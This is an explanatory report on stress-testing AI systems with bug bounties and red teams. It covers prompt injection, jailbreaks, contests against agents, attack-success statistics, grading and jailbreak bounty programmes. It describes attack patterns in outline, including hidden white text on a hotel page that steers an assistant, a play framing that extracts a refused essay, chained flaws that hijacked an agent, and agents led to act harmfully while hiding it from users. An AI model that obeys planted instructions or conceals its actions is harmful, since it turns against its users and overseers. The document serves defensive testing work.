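# Stress-Testing Advanced AI Models for Cybersecurity with Bug Bounties and Red Teams

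## How bug bounties and red teams work, and what an AI system gives them to test

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws in a system that fall within published rules. A red team is a group that has the owner's permission to attack a system, by hand or with software the group directs, to expose its weaknesses. Companies used both on ordinary software and networks long before anyone used them on AI models, the trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the vocabulary and contracts come from that older work.

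Bug bounties began almost as a publicity stunt in 1983, when the software company Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system. Netscape followed in 1995 with a programme for a test version of its web browser. Red teams are older and come from the military. In American exercises of the early 1960s, the red side represented the Soviet Union. In 1997 the National Security Agency played the red team in Eligible Receiver, an unannounced Defense Department exercise that included mock cyberattacks.

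### One bounty report, from discovery to disclosure

Many organisations run their bounties through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, two of the best known. The owner of the system writes the rules and supplies the money. Bugcrowd's customers, for example, fund reward pools from which researchers are paid. The platform brings in the researchers, receives their reports and often does the first check.

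Before any reports arrive, the owner sets the scope, a written list of what testers may attack, by what means, and what counts as a finding. It usually comes with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who keep to the rules. A vague scope wastes the owner's time on invalid reports. Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic to its customers' websites, opened an unpaid reporting programme in 2014 that covered all its products and explained few of them. By early 2022 only 158 of 1,197 reports (13%) had proved valid, according to Shah in *Announcing the public launch of Cloudflare's bug bounty program*. In the private, paid programme that Cloudflare added in 2018, 292 of 430 reports (68%) earned a reward. That programme combined payment, hand-picked researchers and better documentation, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from clearer rules.

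A report that security researchers from FearsOff made to Cloudflare in October 2025 shows the usual stages. They had found a gap in the company's web application firewall, which blocks hostile requests before they reach a customer's server. Deshpande, Mitchell and Garofalo explain the cause in *How we mitigated a vulnerability in Cloudflare’s ACME validation logic* (2026). Before issuing a security certificate for a website, the issuer checks who controls the site by requesting a token at a fixed address on it. The firewall could interfere with this check, so Cloudflare's software turned off some firewall features whenever a request carried a token it recognised, without confirming that the token belonged to that website. A request with a token from another site therefore reached the customer's server unfiltered.

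FearsOff submitted the report through HackerOne on 9 October, according to the news site Techzine. Cloudflare dates the submission to 13 October, the day Techzine reports that validation began. A good report contains numbered steps that let a stranger repeat the attack, a working demonstration, and an explanation of what an attacker could gain.

The next step is triage, which means checking whether each reported flaw is real and new, and how severe it is, before anyone fixes it. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* gives a typical time of two to four business days for triage and another four to ten for the customer's own review. At Bugcrowd, an engineer confirms that the flaw is valid and that nobody has reported it before. Some customers then check again. GitLab, which hosts software code, usually trusts HackerOne's validation. When its engineers do repeat an attack, they build their own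 version under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, in case the reporter's demonstration is malicious.

The reward depends on the flaw's severity. Bugcrowd proposes an amount based on the flaw's priority, and the customer adjusts it. GitLab uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that scores a flaw based on facts such as whether the attacker needs an account. Payment times vary. HackerOne says payment typically comes about two weeks after submission. GitLab pays part of most rewards at triage and may pay the rest after 30 days, even if nobody has confirmed a fix.

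A flaw is called a zero-day until the software's maker fixes it, whether or not the maker knows about it. Cloudflare's fix, which Techzine dates to 27 October, was a small code change, so the software now relaxes the firewall only when the token is valid for that particular website. After a fix, some programmes ask the researcher to try the attack again before they mark the report as resolved. HackerOne's *Report States* lists this stage as "Retesting".

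Disclosure comes last, and the owner controls much of it. Under the July 2026 version of HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a resolved report in a programme with the default setting becomes public within 30 days of a request if neither side objects. Other programmes require the owner's explicit consent or rule out publication. Cloudflare (2026) published its account of the FearsOff flaw on 19 January, a little over three months after the report. That is slightly longer than the 45 to 90 days that CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* describes as normal. CERT/CC, which coordinates such disclosures, treats any deadline as the start of a negotiation.

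### A red-team engagement

A red team works to a contract, or an agreed plan if it is in-house, with an objective and an end date. The objective is an outcome, such as reading the finance director's mail within six weeks, and the team may take any route the rules allow. In ordinary security work, the defenders often get no warning, unlike in a penetration test, where they know testers are coming.

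The rules of engagement set the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate and the legal position. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) sets out duties on both sides. The host organisation states what results it wants, protects testers who act in good faith, and allows them to publish after a grace period. The team stays within the agreed bounds and puts the host's goals first. Not every contract allows publication. Bugcrowd recommends coordinated disclosure for new public programmes, but its default for on-demand bug bounties and for Pen Test MAX, a penetration-testing service, is no disclosure.

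A bug bounty pays researchers for the flaws they find, so a month without reports costs the owner little in rewards, but the owner cannot tell whether the system is sound or the researchers have lost interest. A red team is paid whether or not it breaks in. The owner knows who tried, for how long and with what goal, and so learns something even from a failed attack.

### Four layers of an AI product

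Suppose a travel company offers customers an AI assistant for booking trips. The assistant runs on servers and accounts like those of any other online business, and they fail in familiar ways. For example, an employee pastes an access token into a public page, and a stranger uses it to read customer records. GitLab's procedure for leaked tokens applies unchanged. There is nothing to patch, so the company revokes the token and finds out who used it.

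The application runs on those servers. It connects the model to the company's booking system and gives the model its instructions. A model that can take many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or command line, is called an agent. The typical flaw here is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content the model reads make it act against its user or owner. For example, a hotel might add white text to its white web page with an instruction for AI assistants to rank that hotel first. An assistant that reads the page and follows the instruction would give a biased answer to a customer who asked for a fair comparison.

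The safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop the model from giving harmful help. They often include a classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Their typical flaw is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. For example, an AI homework tutor might refuse to write a pupil's essay, but produce the whole essay when the pupil asks for a play in which a character reads one aloud.

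The last thing to test is the model itself, which can have flaws that don't come from the surrounding software. For example, models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data, including private details, when prompted in certain ways. The model and its safeguards overlap, because the developer trains some of the safeguards into the model.

A jailbreak is an attack by the user, while a prompt injection is usually an attack on the user by someone else. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) also uses "prompt injection" for instructions a user types that override a chatbot's restrictions. Because usage varies, a scope should define both terms.

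### How far the old practice carries over

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cyber red-teaming and should borrow its methods. They point to a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described planning before an engagement or scanning the surrounding system. Real attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is an AI component. A leak of the travel company's records matters just as much to its customers whether it happens through the model or through a stolen token.

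Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from other software and that security habits would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Proponents of this view want separate disclosure centres and bounties for AI. Sinha and colleagues reply that the flaws do not differ in kind even if the systems do, and that safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole. Their reply is convincing for the application and the servers, but the analogy with other software is weaker for the model and its safeguards, as the bounty life cycle shows.

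That cycle depends on flaws being reproducible. HackerOne pays only for flaws that others can reproduce, and Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* lists "Not Reproducible" among the grounds for rejection. But a model may answer the same request differently each time. Bozdemir and colleagues encountered this problem in a ten-day contest that HackerOne ran with the hacker-training company Hack The Box in September 2025. Even an attack that the designers had planned for might not work on every try, so they judged players by the outcome rather than by how they reached it.

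Suppose a jailbreak works on one attempt in twenty, and attempts are independent. An analyst who tries it five times has about a 77% chance (0.95<sup>5</sup>) of seeing no success, and may well close the report. An attacker who automates a hundred attempts has an over 99% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>) of succeeding at least once. A useful report on an AI flaw therefore gives an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim under stated conditions. The conditions matter as much as the rate. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers said they need to know the model, its version, the channel the reporter used to access it and the reporter's location. Most of the 12 reporting systems in that survey asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text.

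Repairing an AI model is harder still. In April 2025 Cloudflare contained another flaw from its bounty programme within 22 hours of the report, and published the details the next month in *Resolving a request smuggling vulnerability in Pingora* (2025). AI developers have no equivalent remedy for most jailbreaks. They can train the model to refuse one wording, or filter it out, but a different wording may still work. Sinha and colleagues compare this to the problem of image classifiers being fooled by small alterations to a picture, on which researchers had made little progress after more than a decade of study.

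Bug bounty platforms' rules on bypassed fixes are awkward for the owner of an AI model, who pays the rewards. At HackerOne, a researcher who gets round a fix must file a new report, and at Bugcrowd a flaw that still works after its fix counts as unique and can earn another reward. Under such rules, the owner may have to pay for every paraphrase that gets past a safeguard, but if all paraphrases count as duplicates, researchers have little reason to look for more. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording an unpatchable weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate instance of it. Security catalogues already separate kinds of software weakness from individual flaws in this way. Disclosure rules also need rethinking because they depend on a fix. GitLab publishes 90 days after a patch, and HackerOne's automatic publication applies only to resolved reports, so neither timetable starts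 for a weakness that has no patch.

Sinha and colleagues point to a precedent in Spectre, a family of processor flaws with no general cure. The industry has lived with it for years by blocking known attacks and adding layers of defence that make new ones harder. The Hack The Box contest offers some support for layering. About 98% of the 217 active players solved the easiest task, but only 34% solved the last, which required several steps. Some players never attempted the last task, and it was a single puzzle built for a game, so the gap is only a hint about how well layered defences work.

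Older practice also assumes that each flaw has one owner. OpenAI patched a flaw that let researchers extract training data, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations do not by default pass on the reports they receive, so anyone who finds a flaw in many models has to notify each developer separately.

A CVSS score rates severity by the damage to the system under attack, but a jailbreak may do that system no damage. Its severity depends instead on the value of the answer it extracts. Sinha and colleagues report criticism that jailbreak researchers fail to check whether a web search would have turned up the same material. The same jailbreak is far more serious on a model that can find zero-days than on a weak model that gives bad advice. For prompt injection, severity depends on what the application lets the model do. The hotel's white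 text costs a customer some money if the assistant only gives advice, and far more if it can also read mail and make payments. Either kind of flaw can become more severe without changing if someone installs a better model or connects another tool.

### Three questions for testers

Testing of AI systems for security therefore divides into three questions, which call for different testers and different rules.

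To test whether an AI system's safeguards can be bypassed, the tester plays a user who wants forbidden help. The people at risk are mostly outsiders who never used the product, whereas ordinary red-teaming deals mainly with harm to the organisation that commissions it.

One question for testers is whether an attacker can turn the product against its user. The tester plays a third party who plants text where the model will read it or attacks the software around the model. This question is the closest to traditional security work, and the advice of Sinha and colleagues needs the least adjustment here.

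Evaluators can also test how well the model itself can attack. The bounty life cycle has no equivalent, because the tester is measuring an ability and there may be no flaw to report. Evaluators give the model hacking exercises, or run it on a simulated network, and record how far it gets. The better the model is at hacking, the more its owner should spend on testing its safeguards, to find jailbreaks before someone else does.

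## Running a professional red-team test of an AI system

A red-team test of an AI system follows roughly the same steps as a test of an office network, though the details of every step differ. The owner and the testers first decide what kind of attacker and harm to test for, set the scope, and agree on how much the testers may see. The testers then attack the system, grade the results and report them. The owner makes repairs and asks the testers to try again.

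### Naming the attacker and the harm

Suppose the travel company wants a test of its booking assistant. A good brief would be to find out whether a hotel that controls only its own web page can make the assistant book a room the customer didn't ask for. This specifies the attacker, the attacker's means, and a result anyone can check, whereas "Is the assistant secure?" is too vague to test. Without a specific brief, testers tend to report whatever was easiest to find, and the company gets a list of embarrassing answers that nobody can rank.

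Microsoft's AI red team gave similar advice in January 2025 in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. It recommended starting from what a system can do and where people will use it, then working back from a harmful result to the attacks that could cause it. In one case, a video-processing AI application contained an outdated media component that an attacker could use to make the server send unauthorized requests. Web testers have known about this kind of flaw for years, but testers briefed to look only for jailbreaks would have missed it.

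Developers of the most capable models start from larger harms. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the 2026 safety report for that family of models, names three: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. According to the card, serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, and worries less about tricks that work on one task.

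Even a jailbreak that usually works will probably fail during a long attack if one blocked exchange ruins the attack. If it gets each exchange past the safeguards 95% of the time, its chance of getting through 50 in a row is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%. This reasoning doesn't apply if the attacker can rephrase a blocked request and carry on, or if the harm needs only one answer, such as a leaked passport number at the travel company. In the threat model for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI still puts reusable attacks first but also tracks single-task failures that would enable an important step.

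### Scope and stop conditions

The scope of an AI test should specify the model version, which safeguards are on, which tools the model can use and what counts as success. A narrow scope costs less and makes results easier to compare between releases, but a broad scope catches attacks that combine weaknesses in different layers.

A red-team test with a narrow scope can miss attacks that combine different kinds of flaws. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team found two ordinary software flaws and at first thought them useless because other protections stood in the way. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half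 the time, letting an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. If the scope had covered only the software, the testers might have dismissed both flaws as harmless.

The owner often supplies the list of forbidden requests too. This settles arguments about what the policy prohibits, but the testers then learn little about harms the owner did not think of. Testers also need to state the pass mark, because readers cannot infer it from a word like "universal". The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. Another team might require it to succeed on all of them.

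Before they begin, testers should agree on when to stop. If they stop at the first success and divide one by the number of tries, they will overstate the success rate. For a true rate of 5%, this method reports about 16% on average, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. Running a fixed number of attempts avoids the problem.

Other stop conditions protect people. Testers should halt if they reach real customers' data, find traces of a genuine intruder, or see an automated attacker leave the test environment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. When the forbidden answer would be dangerous, testers should stop once they have shown that the model will give it.

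### How much the testers may see

In the simplest arrangement, testers use the public product through an ordinary account. They face the same obstacles as a real attacker, including account bans. This is the right choice for learning what an outsider could currently do, but it is a slow way to find weaknesses because testers cannot see which layer of safeguards stopped them. If they find nothing, the owner may not know whether the safeguards were strong or the testers spent their time opening new accounts.

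The owner can also turn off some safeguards to see what would happen if one layer failed. When AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI supplied model versions with certain guardrails removed and switched off individual protections so that testers could probe the parts separately. The results can mislead if they are quoted without these conditions. A jailbreak that works on the bare model may not work on the finished product, and a high refusal rate from the bare model does not measure how well the filters work.

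The most generous arrangement, which testers call grey-box access, adds internal details. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed AISI the exact wording of its policies, the conversation monitor's written reasoning, and the classifiers' real-time outputs. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round, often within hours. Some allowed long tasks, such as developing working attacks on software flaws.

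Giving testers inside knowledge makes each hour of testing more productive and accounts for attackers who might learn the same things over months. It can also make the product look easier to break than it is. By the later stages of the 2025 biological tests, developing a universal attack set off so many moderation flags that a real attacker would probably have lost the account. AISI's testers kept going because OpenAI had turned off bans for them. A good report therefore records both whether an attack worked and how many flags it triggered during development.

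### Attacking by hand

Testers usually begin by hand, because a person can notice an odd refusal and form a theory about it. Microsoft's red team found that simple methods often work as well as mathematical ones, and that real attackers tend to prefer the simple methods. Testers also come up with the attack ideas that software can later vary.

AISI's 2026 test of GPT-5.5's safeguards is a good example of expert red-teaming. OpenAI provided a set of malicious hacking requests, and after six hours AISI's experts found a single technique that got the model to answer all of them, including in long sessions where it acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it sent AISI had a configuration error, so AISI could not check whether the final set-up stopped the attack.

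A red-team report is more useful if it says how long it took to break the system, not just that it was broken. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that AISI had broken every system it tested, but the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The time also depends on the target. In one comparison, jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. These times were achieved by some of the most practised jailbreakers in the world. A newcomer might need weeks or give up, but might also need no time at all if an expert publishes the technique.

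### Attacking with software

An automated attacker generates attempts, reads the replies and tries again, far more often than a person could. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the method of OpenAI's automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, as self-play. Automated attackers are good at covering many variants of a known idea and at repeating old attacks on each new release, but they can also find new attacks. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

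OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 AI chip to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the family, solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it while blocking was off, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak solved 10.0%, which fell to 0% after further repairs.

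The comparison with blocking turned off is worth copying because some jailbreaks get past the safeguards but leave the model confused, and counting only refusals would overstate how well they work. However, the 0% applies only to that one attack. AISI found others and expects more red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

FAR.AI tested the same model and three others with software that broke known jailbreak techniques into parts and recombined them. The software sent the four models several hundred thousand prompts. It jailbroke the weakest, Grok 4.5, in every field tested with $58 of attempts. It found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

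Both results can be right, because FAR.AI imitated a low-effort attacker with a fixed toolkit, while AISI used experts who had inside information and adapted to what they saw. Since the tests differed in both skill and access, we can't tell from them which mattered more. A buyer who read only one result might think the safeguards close to unbreakable (from FAR.AI's) or useless (from AISI's).

FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), notes that dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found can give a misleading cost per jailbreak, because hundreds of them may be small variants of one another. The report also estimates the cost of finding the first jailbreak, since an attacker needs only one.

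### Public contests against agents

A public contest gives an owner many more human attackers than a contract would. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 of the attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. Attacks through outside content, such as a planted document, succeeded more often than attacks typed in directly.

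The 3.4% figure makes the agents look safer than they were because it includes the failed attempts that preceded each successful attack. When the organisers evaluated models with attacks collected in the contest, a single query produced violations for 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours. With ten queries, the share approached 100% for most models.

A later contest tested whether an attack could also stay hidden from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which drew 464 participants with a $40,000 prize pool. The attackers could plant text in one place, such as an email or a code file. They had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in its final reply. They succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5%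 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even so, participants got Opus 4.5 to carry out 13 of the 37 harmful actions in the main contest at least once. An owner who cares about a particular action, such as an unauthorised payment, should ask for this coverage figure as well as the average. Participants' skill also varied widely. The contest's most widely reusable attack template presented the agent's task as a simulation and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One person produced all of its versions, so finding one highly skilled tester may be more useful than hiring a hundred average ones.

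Attackers in the contest had the advantage of seeing the conversation before they planted their text and knowing exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attackers who adjust their approach over several turns.

The organiser, Gray Swan, has since run more rounds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI developer Reflection published in November, reports five between early 2026 and August. Reflection was also taking part in a three-week public bounty targeting the agent software that companies deploy.

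### Grading the outputs

Testers have to decide which attempts succeeded. Ordinary software can easily check some outcomes, such as whether the agent made a payment. Deciding whether an answer would really help a criminal takes judgement, and people are too slow to read hundreds of thousands of replies. Most large tests therefore use a second model to grade replies against a written marking scheme.

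Dziemian and colleagues combined a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action with a model that scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on points such as whether it hid the attack. The reply had to score above 7. They chose that threshold from experience in earlier contests and did not tune it on their own data, so a different threshold might have changed the rates.

Small differences in the definition of success also matter. In a contest for human attackers described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attack counted only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. The researchers' automated attacks had to complete only the attacker's task. The paper's main results use the easier test for both, so that people and software are compared fairly.

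Graders make mistakes that can distort the measured attack success rate. *AI Security Leaderboard* had people check a sample of its grader's decisions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the grader had missed 21 of 85 real successes (24.7%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 87 failures as successes (4.6%). If those rates held everywhere and half of all attacks succeeded, the grader would report a success rate of about 40%. If only 1% succeeded, it would report about 5%, and about six out of seven of its flags would be false. People therefore need to check every flagged success when the reported rate is low, and a sample of the apparent failures when it is high.

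The choice of denominator can change the success rate even more. In Gray Swan's contest, participants could try an attack many times before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divided by attempts. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the report states the denominator.

### What a success rate means

The earlier example of a jailbreak that works on one attempt in twenty follows a general formula. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

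OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got through, and at that rate, ten independent tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>, or about 59%. The 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from 88.4% to 94.4%, so this probability could be anywhere from about 44% to 71%.

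| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99% | over 99% |

If *n* independent tries all fail, testers can use a similar calculation to put an upper bound *p* on the success rate. The bound is the rate at which all *n* tries would fail 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 100 failures, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. But at a 3% rate, the next 100 tries would still have a 95% chance of at least one success. To lower the bound to one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 tries without a success.

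Real attempts are not independent, which can raise or lower the true chance of success. Some requests are easier to get answered than others. Suppose each try works 17% of the time on half of the requests and never works on the other half. The average is still 8.5%, but ten tries at a randomly chosen request succeed only 42% of the time, because repeating an impossible request doesn't help. Similarly, 3,000 rewordings of one idea amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent tries, and if they all fail, that is little evidence that a different idea would fail too.

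Attackers gain an advantage by adapting to a model's responses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the 91.5% comes from a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had written to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to reduce the risk that Astra had merely learned its training examples. The test still did not include an attacker who could read Astra's refusals and write new prompts in response, as a real one would.

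Attackers can reuse an attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked a second time. A success rate of 0.5% per attempt therefore understates the risk from an attacker who has already found a working attack, because their next try may have an even chance of succeeding. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues more generally that adaptive attacks get past published defences. Dziemian and colleagues note that fixed attacks had a reported success rate of zero against some of those defences.

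The 59% is therefore a teaching example, not a forecast for ChatGPT. OpenAI tested the model alone, without the product's classifiers and account bans, which would stop some attempts and limit how many an attacker gets. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if all of the attacker's attempts within the budget failed. A buyer should look for that kind of scoring.

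OpenAI's card contains a second 8.5% figure, which is easy to confuse with the first. This one is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 prompt injection attempts would succeed, in a test using attacks from past contests. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an 8.5% chance over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt.

### Reporting, repairing and retesting

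A useful finding includes the model version, the success rate, the safeguards in place, how the testers graded the attempts, a full transcript, and a severity rating. For Astra, OpenAI rated severity first by how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocked, then by how much of its ability the model retained. The company says it is working with others in the industry on a common rating system, which would make reports from different teams easier to compare.

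The right fix depends on which layer failed. AISI's work on biological safeguards in 2025 produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product's software, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of the classifiers. The two teams met about once a week, so AISI could attack each repaired version soon after it was ready. OpenAI concluded that ongoing testing can examine safeguards in more depth than a single test before launch.

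Testers should first repeat the original attack enough times that luck is an unlikely explanation for its failure. If the attack used to work half the time, five failures in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time, so five clean runs are decent evidence of a repair. If it worked one time in ten, testers need 29 clean runs for similar confidence. They should then try variations of the attack, and finally have someone look for new ways to attack the repaired system. For Astra, OpenAI repeated known jailbreaks and systematically varied them, and neither the originals nor the variations produced a working exploit in its benchmark. A search for new methods found more jailbreaks, which OpenAI then had to address.

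Readers should be careful with claims like "we blocked all identified jailbreaks". OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 says the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak from the outside red-teaming campaigns, but it also says AISI could not verify that configuration against its own six-hour jailbreak. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that the model was already available to the public.

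### In-house or outside testers

An in-house team can have full access to the system and start work quickly. OpenAI's own red-teamers could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and one measured part of their automated work used about 200,000 chip-hours. Few outsiders could get that much access or computing power. In-house testers are also well placed to rerun old attacks before every release. However, they lack independence because they share their colleagues' assumptions and report to managers who may have a launch date to meet.

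Private firms bring different habits and experience from other clients. OpenAI used four firms for GPT-5.6 and four for Astra, and it values long relationships because the testers don't have to relearn the system each time. But a firm that hopes for another contract has some reason to go easy on the client. The Astra firms found no jailbreak that met the criteria. OpenAI's account omits the number of distinct attacks they tried, so readers cannot use the 3/*n* rule to judge how strong this evidence is.

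Government testers do not rely on the developer for income and can bring national security knowledge that companies lack, but they need the developer's permission to test. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes a case where a developer apparently refused. In any case, most businesses could not get AISI, the UK body, to test their product.

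Contests are cheap per attempt. The $40,000 prize pool of Gray Swan's contest comes to about 15 cents per attempt and under $5 per success, not counting the cost of running the models and building the scenarios. But the owner gives up control over what gets tested, because participants choose which model and scenario to attack, and an unpopular one may get little attention.

A company like the travel agency could sensibly run its own set of old attacks against every release and hire an outside team whenever the assistant gains a new power, such as making payments. The contract should give the outside team the exact version that customers will use and time to retest it after repairs. It should also let the team state in its own words what it could not check.

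## Paying outsiders to defeat a model's safeguards

Most bug bounties for AI products exclude jailbreaks. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, compared seven developers and found only one bounty for universal jailbreaks, run by Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own that September in *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI thought such programmes could help the way disclosure schemes help ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

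Anthropic and OpenAI give researchers a fixed list of forbidden questions and pay the full reward only for a technique that gets the model to answer all of them. This way, they avoid paying for every reworded prompt.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because serious misuse takes many exchanges. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that someone without expert training would need dozens of answers, over weeks or months, to build a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker if a little guidance is enough, and a bounty for universal jailbreaks doesn't test that case well.

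### Writing the rules

The choice of questions can decide the result of a bounty. In Anthropic's first bounty of this kind, over 30 reports contained answers to the easiest of the ten questions, but only four contained answers to the hardest. If a jailbreak must get the model to answer every question, one nearly impossible question can make weak safeguards look unbeatable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), which describes that bounty, recommends questions that a real attacker would need answered.

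The rules must also define what counts as an answer, because a model may respond with something vague or wrong. Sharma and colleagues put each question to a version of the model trained without refusals and listed the details its answers usually contained. A second model then gave each submitted answer points for the listed details it included. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unrestricted model's average.

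Participants found ways to exploit this marking. Some reworded a question until it was almost harmless, and others produced very long answers that gained points through their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants had mostly exploited the grader rather than defeated the safeguards. In later automated tests, they also checked that each answer addressed the original question, and a bounty should include the same check.

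Partial credit gives researchers a reason to report a technique that gets a model to answer, say, seven questions out of ten, which the developer would want to know about. Anthropic scaled its payments to the number of questions answered. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) is stricter and asks for a single prompt that gets all five questions answered from a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI may pay for partial success, but doesn't promise to.

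Both companies vet applicants and make them sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic also gave participants access to unreleased safeguards so that it could fix weaknesses before criminals could use them. Its current programme offers free access to a copy of its latest model with the same classifiers that customers face.

### One submission, from application to payment

Suppose a researcher called Priya applies to a bounty with ten questions and a top reward of $15,000. She describes her earlier jailbreak work, signs an NDA, and receives the questions and access to the model. After 60 hours she finds a technique that seems to work and submits her prompts and the model's answers.

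The unrestricted model averages 8 points on one question, so Priya needs 4, and her answer scores 5. On another, the model averages 12, so she needs 6, but her answer scores 4. Six of her ten answers pass. The company tells her which ones passed, but not their scores. The rules allow one retry, so she improves the four that failed, and two of them now pass.

Staff then check that she used the same technique throughout, that nobody had reported it before, and that the classifiers were at fault. Anthropic once received a report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let the system send up to 128 more tokens (roughly a paragraph) after the classifier flagged the answer. The error was worth fixing, but it was not evidence of how well the classifier recognises harmful text.

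If each answered question earns $1,500, Priya receives $12,000, or $200 an hour. The developer could instead pay $750 per question and reserve $7,500 as a bonus for a complete set, in which case she would receive $6,000. That schedule reserves more of the money for the most dangerous result, but gives her less reason to report an incomplete one. OpenAI's rules would not guarantee her any payment for answering most, but not all, of the questions.

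### The programmes compared

Anthropic offered its first large reward in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* and raised it the next year, on terms given in Anthropic (2025). *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes its current rules. OpenAI doubled its reward on 9 July and made its programme ongoing (OpenAI, 2026). In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

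| Programme | Dates | Top reward | Who can enter | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private | Applications to August 2024 | $15,000 | Invited applicants | Unreleased classifiers, ten CBRN questions |
| Anthropic, public challenge | 3–10 February 2025 | $20,000 | Anyone | Demonstration system, eight chemical-weapons questions |
| Anthropic, private | To 18 May 2025 | $25,000 | Invited applicants | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, CBRN |
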